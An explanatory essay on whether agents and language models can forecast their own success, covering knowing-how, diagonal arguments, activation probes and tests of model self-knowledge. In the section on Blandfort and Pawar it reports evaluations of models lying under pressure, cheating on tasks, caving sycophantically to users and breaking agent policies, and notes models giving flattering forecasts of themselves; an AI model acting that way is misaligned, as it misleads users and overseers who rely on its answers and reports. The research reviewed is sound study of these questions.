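Now give Maisy a printed list of all 1,000 three-digit codes, and tell her that one of them opens the safe. She knows that something she could dial would open it. She does not know which code to dial. If $K$ means "Maisy knows that", the difference is in the order of the symbols:

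$$K\,\exists c\,(c \text{ opens the safe}) \qquad\qquad \exists c\,K\,(c \text{ opens the safe})$$

The formula on the left means that the person knows some code works. The one on the right means that there is a particular code the person knows to work. Only the left formula is true of Maisy, while both are true of a banker who has memorised the code.

This is a problem for one attempt to repair the conditional analysis. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, propose that someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to her and, if she tries that action, she does the thing. This helps with Lehrer's sweets, provided that no available action would lead him to take one. But if the code is 417, dialling 417 seems to be available to Maisy, and the safe would open if she tried it. They could answer that dialling 417 isn't practically available to someone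 who has no reason to pick it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that they don't explain practical availability in more basic terms, so it is hard to tell whether they are entitled to this answer.

*Constructive Knowledge*, a paper on the logic of what agents can achieve, sets a stricter standard, under which an agent who can bring something about should know enough to identify a strategy that works and have enough control to carry it out. By this standard, the banker can open the safe but a robber without the code can't.

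Maisy may still be able to open the safe by going through the list. If each code takes her 10 seconds, she can know before she starts that she will finish in under three hours. But if the lock shuts for good after three wrong codes, her chance of opening it is 0.3%. So whether she can open the safe also depends on how many attempts she gets, as it did for the model with one right answer in five. Going through the list also works only because she can tell from the door when she has found the right code. A model that writes one good proof in 1,000 attempts is much less useful to someone who can't tell which proof is good.

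Knowing that one can do something therefore sometimes takes much less work than knowing how. Someone who says she could name ten things to sell at a garage sale, before she has thought of any, is in Maisy's position with an unlimited number of attempts. She doesn't know what she will say, but she has good reason to think she will find enough with a short search.

### A task that defeats its own forecast

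Imagine a robot with a built-in forecaster, a program that takes a description of any task and predicts whether the robot will succeed at it. The robot follows instructions perfectly and can run the forecaster itself. We give it a task in which it succeeds if it presses a button, but it must first run the forecaster on this same task. It must then press the button if the forecast is "failure" and leave it alone if the forecast is "success".

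The robot does the opposite of whatever the forecaster predicts about this task, so the forecaster can avoid a mistake only by giving no answer. Giving probabilities doesn't help much, because we can tell the robot to fail if the forecast is 50% or higher and succeed if it is lower. A forecast of 90% is then followed by failure and a forecast of 40% by success, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

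Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. To see why, suppose we number all the programs that answer yes or no, and write their answers in a table with one row for each program and one column for each question. Three of them might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Program 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Program 3 | no | no | **yes** |

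The answers on the diagonal are yes, no, yes. Reversing each one gives no, yes, no, which differs from program 1 on question 1, from program 2 on question 2 and from program 3 on question 3. However long the table is, the reversed diagonal can't match any row. The robot's task uses the same trick, because it reverses the forecaster's answer at the one place where the forecaster is predicting the effect of its own answer.

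The halting problem is to determine whether a program will finish or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input. If one could, we could use it to write a new program that predicted its own behaviour from its own description, then looped for ever if the prediction was "finishes" and stopped if it was "never finishes". The prediction would be wrong either way. Running a program doesn't solve the problem either. If it stops within a million steps, we have our answer, but if it is still running, it might be about to stop or might never do so.

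Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applied this result to what he calls deciders, meaning anything that takes in information, processes it, and gives a decision, such as a thermostat or a person. Lloyd assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of any decider, so his results cover a dog deciding whether to fight or run away. It follows that no general method can predict, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision and what the decision will be. A decider that can simulate others must sometimes give a wrong answer or none when asked about its own future decisions.

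### Decisions with a deadline

Real decisions have deadlines, and Lloyd accepts that this changes the problem. If the dog hasn't decided to run by a certain moment, it has to fight. If failing to decide in time counts as a no, a program can predict every decision by simulating the decider until the deadline, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) also explains. But this saves no work, so Lloyd asks whether another method could always get the answer sooner.

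Suppose that every program has 1,000 steps in which to answer yes or no. No forecaster can predict every program's answer correctly in 900 steps or fewer. If one existed, we could write a program that runs the forecaster on the program's own code and then gives the opposite answer, which takes another 50 steps. The program would answer by step 950, within its limit, and the forecast would be wrong.

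A slower forecaster can escape. If it takes 1,000 steps to predict no, our program has no time left to answer yes, and its silence makes the prediction correct. So a forecaster can be right about every program with a deadline, but for some of them it has to use up roughly the time that the program itself has. (The invented numbers hide some bookkeeping, because a rigorous proof has to count the extra steps that one program needs to run another.)

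Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this method in 1965 to prove that computers given enough extra time can solve yes-or-no problems that no program can solve within the original limit, a result now called the time hierarchy theorem. One such problem is predicting the answers of all the programs that run within the limit. Lloyd adds that, if the limit is $T$ steps, a program can work out the reversed diagonal in roughly $T^2$ steps.

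Two limits follow for forecasts of ability. If some tasks have no deadline, no forecaster can be correct about every task. If every task has a deadline, a forecaster can be correct about all of them, but it can't always finish in fewer steps than the deadline allows. Both limits apply to methods meant to work for all tasks. For any single task with a yes-or-no outcome, a correct forecast exists, and a program could store it. An outsider can easily predict even the robot's button by running the robot's forecaster and reversing the result.

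Lloyd sometimes claims more than the theorem proves. He writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must do "on average" at least as much computation as we do. The theorem shows only that a general method must *sometimes* be slow, so the method could still be quick on nearly every decision that anyone cares about. The theorem is also about the number of steps, not the time they take, so a fast computer could finish its forecast before a slow decider reached a decision. Lloyd himself imagines a computer doing this with a simulated brain.

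His own example from ordinary life supports the same conclusion. For years he had lunch with his wife at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, studied the menu for a long time, and ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that he might choose anything, but his wife always knew what he would order. Remembering his previous lunches would have been enough, and she presumably didn't simulate his brain. If she had announced her prediction, he could have ordered something else to prove her wrong, but most people aren't trying to do that when they order lunch.

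### When a cheap test is enough

Suppose a program can only multiply, using the method children learn at school. It makes no mistakes with numbers of up to 500 digits, but fails if either number is longer because its working memory has no room for it. To predict whether it will succeed, we count the digits. For two 500-digit numbers, this means counting 1,000 digits, while the multiplication itself takes 500 × 500 = 250,000 single-digit multiplications.

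The count gives a perfect forecast, with an AUROC of 1 and no overconfidence, for a small fraction of the work of trying. This doesn't conflict with the theorems, because the program can only multiply, so it can't run our forecast and do the opposite. Lloyd similarly points out that a thermostat is so simple that a person or a more capable computer can predict everything it does.

We also predict less by counting the digits than Lloyd's forecasters have to. They must predict a decider's yes or no, which is the decision itself, but we learn only that the program will get the right answer, without learning what that answer is. A forecast of success can leave out most of what makes a task laborious, which is one reason to hope that it will often take little computation.

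A similar check can predict some failures of language models. Harding and Sharadin note that most language models have a fixed context window, a limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Counting the words or parts of words in a document is enough to show that it is too long for the model to read in one go. But the model may still fail on a document that fits, so the count reliably predicts failure but not success. Whether anything inside a model gives a better forecast has to be measured.

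People's limits are less sharp. Someone who can usually repeat seven digits after hearing them once can predict from the number of digits that she has little chance with 20 and an excellent chance with three, but with seven or eight she can only give a probability. Counting also helps only if length determines the outcome. Everyone who says the months of the year backwards has the same twelve to recite, but some hospital patients without cognitive impairment did it without error and others did not.

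## Whether a language model's state before it answers predicts success

A word count can show that a document is too long for a language model to read, but most of a model's failures have less obvious causes. The model processes the whole question before it writes the first word of its answer, so researchers can search the results of that processing for signs of whether the answer will be right.

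A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The activations for the question's last token can draw on the whole question. Researchers record these activations before the model answers, mark the answer right or wrong, and repeat this for thousands of questions. They then train a probe to predict the marks from the activations, and test it on new questions.

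The idea goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, who trained models to estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, so if a model got 20 of them right, its target was two thirds. They gave the model an extra output and adjusted the whole model until this output came close to the targets. After training on trivia alone, their largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. (The measure can mislead. Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked for a composite number up to 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random.)

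Adjusting the whole model may create a forecast that wasn't there before. The later probe studies mostly leave the model unchanged and train only the probe.

### A direction for success

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple probe on six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. At one layer, they averaged the activations for all the questions a model got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and for all those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how far its activations $h$ lie in that direction from the midpoint $\mu$:

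$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (4, 1) for successes and (2, 1) for failures. Then $w$ is (2, 0), the midpoint is (3, 1), and a question with activations (5, 3) scores 2. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for successes and failures.

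The researchers found each model's direction from trivia questions. They tested it on questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and which country won an Olympic event, as well as on simple sums and GSM8K. For comparison, they asked each model how confident it was that it would answer correctly, and trained another predictor whose only input was a numerical summary of the question's text. The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the six models.

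| Questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On the four sets of factual questions, the probe predicted success better than stated confidence did for every model. On trivia, the text-only predictor did slightly better than the probe, and a more flexible version of it beat the probe for all six models. But both versions got much worse on new subjects, presumably because they had learned which kinds of trivia question the models tend to get wrong. The probe transferred better, although the simpler text-only predictor still beat it for one model on the questions about medals.

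None of the methods was much use on GSM8K. The direction came from trivia, so the models' activations could still contain information about success in mathematics. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.60 on GSM8K. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.78 for a probe trained on GSM8K itself, using the same model. The two teams prompted and scored the model differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the problem was that the trivia direction didn't transfer well to mathematics.

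Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions scored even lower on the probe than questions the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also measures confidence. But they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when training the probe, so part of its success may come from predicting that a model will decline to answer.

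For one model, Mistral 7B, the correct answers that the probe scored highest were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. So the probe may partly detect how familiar the person in the question is, much as people judge what they know by cue familiarity.

A forecast based on the model's state before it answers may also reflect an answer that the model has largely retrieved. A model needs only a few tokens to give Darwin's birth year, and it could do most of the work of finding them while it processes the question. The forecast would then come before the answer but after most of that work. A word problem with several steps leaves much more to do after the model has processed the question, which may be why its outcome is harder to predict.

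### When the model reasons first

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested models that reason at length before answering. They used problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, because students' results measure how hard each problem is for people. A linear probe (a fixed weighted sum of the activations) predicted difficulty for people well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Its correlations with the models' own success rates were only 0.40 to 0.64.

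It may seem odd that a model's state predicts difficulty for students better than it predicts the model's own success. Part of the explanation may be that the human scores are more precise. They come from a large number of students, but for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the researchers estimated each success rate from only five attempts. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem will get it right all five times 59% of the time, and the problem will then look as easy as one it never misses. Human difficulty is also easier to predict from a question's wording. A predictor that used only the words in the question reached at least 0.72 for human difficulty and at most 0.47 for success rates.

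At every level of reasoning, the probes still predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the true human difficulty scores did, so they had detected something specific to the model.

Users can set GPT-OSS-20B to low, medium or high reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that, between low and high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. (They counted a success when the most common of five answers was right.) But the accuracy figures come from one set of problems, called MATH, and the AUROCs are averages over three sets. Their separate results give a different picture:

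| Problems | Test questions | Accuracy, low to high | AUROC, low | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

On MATH, the AUROC did not fall. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, a harder competition with only 30 test questions. With high reasoning, the model got 28 of them right, so the AUROC there depends on where the probe ranked the two it got wrong.

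The researchers also tried a non-linear probe, a small neural network that can pick up more complicated patterns. With high reasoning, it seemed to recover most of the lost signal, with an average AUROC of 0.76, but its whole advantage over the linear probe came from AIME, where it ranked the same two failures better. It did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K. It also did worse at predicting success rates on the AMC problems, where its correlation under high reasoning was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

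The fall on the AMC problems is harder to dismiss because the model still failed nearly 500 of them with high reasoning. The linear probe's correlation with success rates on these problems also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40.

### Why the forecast gets worse

One possible explanation is that when a model reasons at length, its success is determined during the reasoning, so its state beforehand contains less information about the outcome. The information may also be there in a form that the probe misses, or it may be harder to detect when few answers are wrong.

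There is little evidence that the linear probe misses a more complicated signal. The non-linear probe did poorly on the AMC problems, though Lugoloobi and colleagues had only 640 of them for training, which may be too few for a flexible probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) found that no non-linear method predicted whether a small model's code would work better than a linear probe did, with the linear probe reaching an AUROC of 0.88.

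Their probes also used only one token at a time. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from their activations during reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, while probes that combined many tokens succeeded. Lugoloobi and colleagues might therefore have found more with a probe that combined all the tokens of a question.

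The shortage of wrong answers probably explains some of the decline. If the AMC training problems were about as hard as the test problems, the probe was trained on about 250 wrong answers with low reasoning and only about 100 with high reasoning. On MATH, it still had nearly 500 wrong answers to train on with high reasoning, and it did as well as before.

A perfect forecaster's AUROC can also fall when a model improves. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the forecaster knows exactly how likely the model is to get each kind right.

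| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall accuracy | Forecaster's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.81 |
| High reasoning | 98% | 86% | 92% | 0.70 |

The forecaster has the same information as before, but the two kinds of question now have more similar chances of success, so luck explains more of the difference between successes and failures. A probe's predictions could get worse for the same reason, even if the model's state contained everything that anyone could know in advance.

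The predictor that used only the words in the question also got worse. Its correlation with success rates on the AMC problems fell from 0.42 to 0.25, almost exactly as much as the probe's. This counts against the idea that extra reasoning merely rearranges the signal inside the model, because that would not affect a predictor that does not use the model's activations. Both declines would make sense if there were too few failures, or if more of the outcome depended on the reasoning.

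For some tasks, a model's state does not contain a result until the model has worked it out. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a test in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. On short paths, a probe could tell right positions from wrong ones with a score of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, the score was 0.58.

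Boppana and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of question. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, their probes could often identify the model's final answer near the start of its reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The probe for a model with 1.5 billion parameters also started near chance on MMLU, so a small model may need to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory.

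Results for GPT-OSS-20B are mixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that, before the model reasons, its answers are usually harder to predict from its activations than those of models that don't reason at length. But *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, on two tests of tool use, probes could accurately predict the model's final action before it wrote anything, even at its high reasoning setting. These experiments, like those of Boppana and colleagues, test whether probes can predict what a model will answer or do, not whether the answer will be right.

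Success can be settled during the reasoning without depending much on how a particular attempt happens to go. If DeepSeek-R1 solves a problem once, for example, it will probably solve it again. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) uses 192,315 of the model's attempts at 91,573 problems and predicts whether each attempt succeeds from the results of the others at the same problem, usually just one. This method has an AUROC of 0.87 without using the question or the reasoning.

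But a model may be almost certain to fail a problem because of a step it always gets wrong, without anything in its state indicating this until it reaches that step. This is the more plausible sense in which long reasoning settles success, and it probably explains part of the decline on the AMC problems. Researchers could find out how much it explains by sampling many attempts at each problem and giving the probes equal numbers of failures at every level of reasoning.

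### Information and knowledge

A doctor may be able to tell from a blood sample that a patient has diabetes when the patient doesn't know it. Similarly, a probe can predict from a model's activations that the model will fail, even if the model can't use that information. The researchers supply the connection between activations and success by marking thousands of answers.

A probe may be detecting features of the question rather than anything about the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that if a test mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can do well by detecting which questions mention 2025. Its remedy is to include obscure older questions and compare the probe with a predictor that uses only features such as the question's length, subject and year. Di Cicco controlled for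 the prompt's length but not its words. On similar programming tasks, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that words alone gave AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.86 for two small coding models, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for the probes.

Even a probe that beats a predictor based on the text may only be using a better description of the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by also predicting a model's success from another model's activations. Over all questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well as its own. But models tend to fail on the same questions, so the researchers looked separately at questions that only one of the two models got right. There, a model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage on factual questions and no advantage in mathematics. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, showed the same overall pattern.

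The advantage on factual questions grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that the probe detects whether this particular model has retrieved the fact. In mathematics, a probe applied before the answer seems to detect mostly how difficult the problem is for models in general. *LLM Router* (2026) uses this overlap to predict the success of closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see, from the activations of an open one.

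Information about the model should count as knowledge the model can use only if it affects what the model does, for example by making it decline a question, check its work or state a lower confidence. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions that distinguish people and things a model has information about from those it doesn't. By pushing a model's activations along these directions, Ferrando's group could make it refuse questions or invent answers. So at least one such signal helps control whether a model answers. But this signal reflects familiarity and may differ from the direction that predicts success, whose link with "I don't know" is only a correlation.

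A signal can also predict failure without preventing it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe on a small model could predict from the first step whether the model's reasoning would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.79, almost as well as from the complete reasoning. The model still went on to write further wrong steps. The signal is described in the paper's title as "diagnostic, not causal".

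Stated confidence is another test of whether a model can use the information, and the results vary with the task. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the probe's AUROC on trivia was 0.83 and the model's stated confidence reached only 0.58. On simple sums, however, its stated confidence did better than the probe, at 0.91 against 0.84. The model could evidently report something useful about its chances on sums, while on trivia it left most of the available information unused. (An awkward question format could be part of the reason, since producing a percentage is itself a task demand.)

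Researchers can also use this information from outside the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a program that used probes to send each problem to one of five models or settings, weighing the chance of success against the cost. On MATH, it matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning at about 70% lower cost. The system uses forecasts of success, but none of the models in it has to assess its own chances.

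## Whether a model's forecast is about itself

A student who expects to fail the last question of an exam may be right without knowing anything about herself in particular, because nearly everyone fails it. A language model's forecasts of its own performance can be accurate for the same reason. If the model has a good idea of which questions are hard for everyone, its forecasts will separate successes from failures for other models as well as for itself.

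In the experiments of Ashuach and colleagues, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. So a test that only compares a model's forecasts with its own results can't distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge about difficulty. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a test like this in *AwarenessBench* to measure whether models know the limits of their knowledge. After a model answers a question, they ask it whether it knows how to solve the problem, and they count how often its yes or no matches whether its answer was correct.

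To show that a forecast is about the model itself, researchers need evidence of privileged access, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You feel your own hunger, while a friend has to guess from when you last ate.

The obvious control is to have another model make the forecasts. Let $Q(A \to B)$ be how well model A's forecasts predict model B's results. If A has privileged access, we would expect

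$$Q(A \to A) > Q(B \to A)$$

But A might just be a better judge of difficulty than B. The evidence is more convincing if B also predicts its own results better than A does ($Q(B \to B) > Q(A \to B)$).

A model can fail this test even when its reports about itself look reasonable. A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each word. When researchers asked a model to write a sentence and then report its own temperature, it generally reported a high temperature after a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports that models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence.

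### Comparing models two at a time

Moran and Whiting tested 20 models for what they call individuated metacognition, the ability of a model to judge its own chances on a particular question, without attempting it, using more than what all models know about the question. They asked each model whether it could solve problems from six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each answered yes or no, and the researchers then compared the models in pairs.

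An invented example shows why they did this. Models A and B each forecast whether they can answer four questions, and then try.

| Question | A's forecast | A's result | B's forecast | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | right | yes | right |
| 2 | no | wrong | no | wrong |
| 3 | yes | right | no | wrong |
| 4 | yes | wrong | no | right |

Each model's forecasts have an AUROC of 0.75, but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because it all comes from question 1, which both models found easy, and question 2, which both found hard. On the other two questions, A was the more confident model, and it did better on one and worse on the other.

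Moran and Whiting's measure, pairwise calibration, captures this. For each question, we subtract B's forecast from A's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and get 0, 0, 1 and 1. We do the same with the results and get 0, 0, 1 and −1. We then take the questions two at a time. A pair is concordant if the question with the larger difference in forecasts also has the larger difference in results, and discordant if it has the smaller one. The measure is

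$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_f)(N - T_r)}}$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $N$ is the number of all pairs, and $T_f$ and $T_r$ are the numbers of pairs tied on forecasts and on results. Here there are two concordant pairs and two discordant ones, so τ is 0. If A had said no to question 4 and B had said yes, each model would have known its own strengths, and τ would be 1.

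A high τ doesn't prove self-knowledge, however. Suppose the forecasts are as in the table, but A gets question 4 right and B gets it wrong. Then τ is also 1, but A may just be the stronger and more confident model.

The average τ was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, both slightly above chance. The effect disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only pairs of models with similar accuracy, as one would expect if it came from stronger models being more confident. They also calculated how large τ would be if each model's forecasts were as accurate as before but no two models had difficulty with the same questions. This hypothetical τ was clearly higher than the real one on nearly every benchmark, so most of the information in the models' forecasts about their chances was shared between models.

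The exception was the MATH problems, where the average was 0.072 and the effect remained even when the two models had similar accuracy. But this effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason, and the reasoning models were often solving the problem before they said whether they could. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no reliable effect. Moran and Whiting say this is what one would expect if both were computing rather than introspecting. I find it more puzzling, because two models that each attempt a problem should each learn something about their own attempt. Perhaps models usually don't notice their mistakes, so attempting a problem does little to help them predict whether they'll get it wrong.

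On general knowledge, a single scale of difficulty explained most of the variation in the models' forecasts. The models differed mainly in where on that scale their forecasts changed from yes to no. Even this shared scale was not a very good guide to how hard the questions really were for the models. The two correlated at 0.59, and the correlation fell to 0.23 when the researchers left out questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

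They also asked one typical model on each benchmark (two for general knowledge) the same question 20 times, and compared its share of yes answers with the average forecast of all the models. The average predicted the model's own results better in six of seven comparisons. For GPT-4o on MATH, the average had an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.63 for the model's own answers. This is only limited evidence that models have no special information about themselves, because averaging over many models cancels their individual errors. A panel of doctors may likewise predict a patient's recovery better than she can, even if she knows something about her pain that they don't.

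A bigger limitation is that the yes-or-no format hides differences in confidence. A model that thinks it has a 95% chance of succeeding and one that thinks it has a 60% chance will both say yes. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that models' yes-or-no answers reflect much self-knowledge, but finer forecasts might reflect a little more.

### Asking about itself and about AI in general

Researchers can also keep the forecaster the same and change whom the question is about. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models either about their own behaviour or about "capable AI agents in general". They studied twelve entries from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

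Most of the nine evaluations were about conduct, such as lying under pressure or cheating on a task, and one was about capability. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answered exam questions in many subjects, and a user then challenged its correct answers. The researchers measured how often the model gave in on each subject and asked it to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that the predictions ranked the subjects correctly by how often the model gave in.

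| What the model was given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The small difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. Other models' answers about *themselves*, when averaged together, predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35, though averaging helps here too. A fairer comparison uses a single model's answers, which correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

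Asking a model about itself seems to make its forecasts more flattering but no better at telling hard tasks from easy ones. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only the description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on capability evaluations.

For some evaluations, though, there was hardly anything about itself for a model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour was its own, leaving out measurement noise, as

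$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that the noise allows. On capability, the ratio was about 0.98, so only about 4% of the variation was specific to the model. All the models tended to find the same subjects hard. Even perfect self-knowledge would have added almost nothing to a good knowledge of which subjects are hard for AI, so the lack of a self-advantage there tells us very little.

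That 4% applies to whole subjects, not single questions. Two models can both score 70% in chemistry and still fail on different questions, and Ashuach and colleagues found that models disagreed on a fifth to a quarter of questions. Moran and Whiting's null result is therefore more informative about ability than Blandfort and Pawar's.

At the other extreme, on tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, up to about 97% of the variation was specific to the model. When shown the exact opening of each task, models made better forecasts if asked about themselves (correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 on the two tests) than if asked about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But the averaged answers of other models about themselves did about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so it is hard to attribute the difference to privileged access. The tasks were also long, and the models saw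 only the start.

There is some evidence on the other side. After Blandfort and Pawar allowed for the average behaviour of other models, forecasts made from the exact questions still added a little, with a correlation of 0.12. Some of this could be self-knowledge, but it could also come from a model noticing something about the questions that any careful reader would notice, but that the other models' behaviour didn't reflect.

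### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known evidence for privileged access is older and comes from models that researchers trained for the purpose. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be worked out from one's training data. By this standard, a model that says it is bad at three-digit multiplication may not be introspecting, because if its training data included many corrections of its answers, another model could read them and reach the same conclusion.

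Researchers asked models about short answers they would give in imagined situations. For example, they might show a model an unfinished sentence and ask for the second letter of the word it would add. Without training, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. On new sets of questions, each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on those examples did.

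| Whose behaviour | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model does, so GPT-4o's general superiority can't explain the advantage. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at around 35%. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

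Binder and colleagues suggest that the models did this by self-simulation. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model could internally compute its continuation, "Fuji", and then report its second letter, "u". This would explain why the training did not help with longer answers. Models could not beat the baseline when predicting the main character of a story they would write, or whether they would review a film favourably.

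If this is right, the models did have information about themselves that other models lacked, but they got it by doing the task. The whole task is to produce the word "Fuji", and the model has done everything except output it, like the woman who recites all twelve months in her head. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the related point that the model only needs to read a property off its ordinary processing, not to represent that processing.

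A model that can predict its answer may still be unable to predict whether that answer is right. Binder and colleagues propose that it could detect how strongly it favours one answer and report that as its confidence. This could work well when the model favours its wrong answers less strongly than its right ones, but it would fail on questions where the model strongly favours a wrong answer.

The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted a tendency, whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Blandfort and Pawar add that a model trained on a limited number of examples of another's behaviour is a weak comparison. They prefer to compare a model's forecasts with the measured behaviour of other models. In their study, that measured behaviour was a much better predictor than any self-report.

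Training may not be necessary. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game in which a model sees a multiple-choice question it has already answered, but not its answer. The researchers tell it, sometimes falsely, that the answer was wrong and that it should choose another. To obey, it has to work out what it said. Several models not trained for this changed their answers more often than when told only that the answer had been lost. But some also chose more randomly, which would produce changes even if they didn't know their earlier answers.

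### Twins and grammar

A model might predict its own results better than another model does merely because the same training shapes both its forecasts and its results. A model trained on a great deal of chemistry will be good at chemistry questions, and because the subject is familiar, it may rate them as easy for everyone. Its forecasts will then match its own results better than the forecasts of a model trained mostly on law would, even though it has not assessed its own abilities.

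Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection to Binder and colleagues and propose comparing a model with others that are nearly identical to it. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used to start training. If a model has privileged access, it should predict itself better than it predicts even a nearly identical model.

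They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For a pair $S_1$ and $S_2$, they measured what a model knows about the grammar by the probabilities it assigns:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They then asked the model in words which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. If the model's answers draw on its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match those probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

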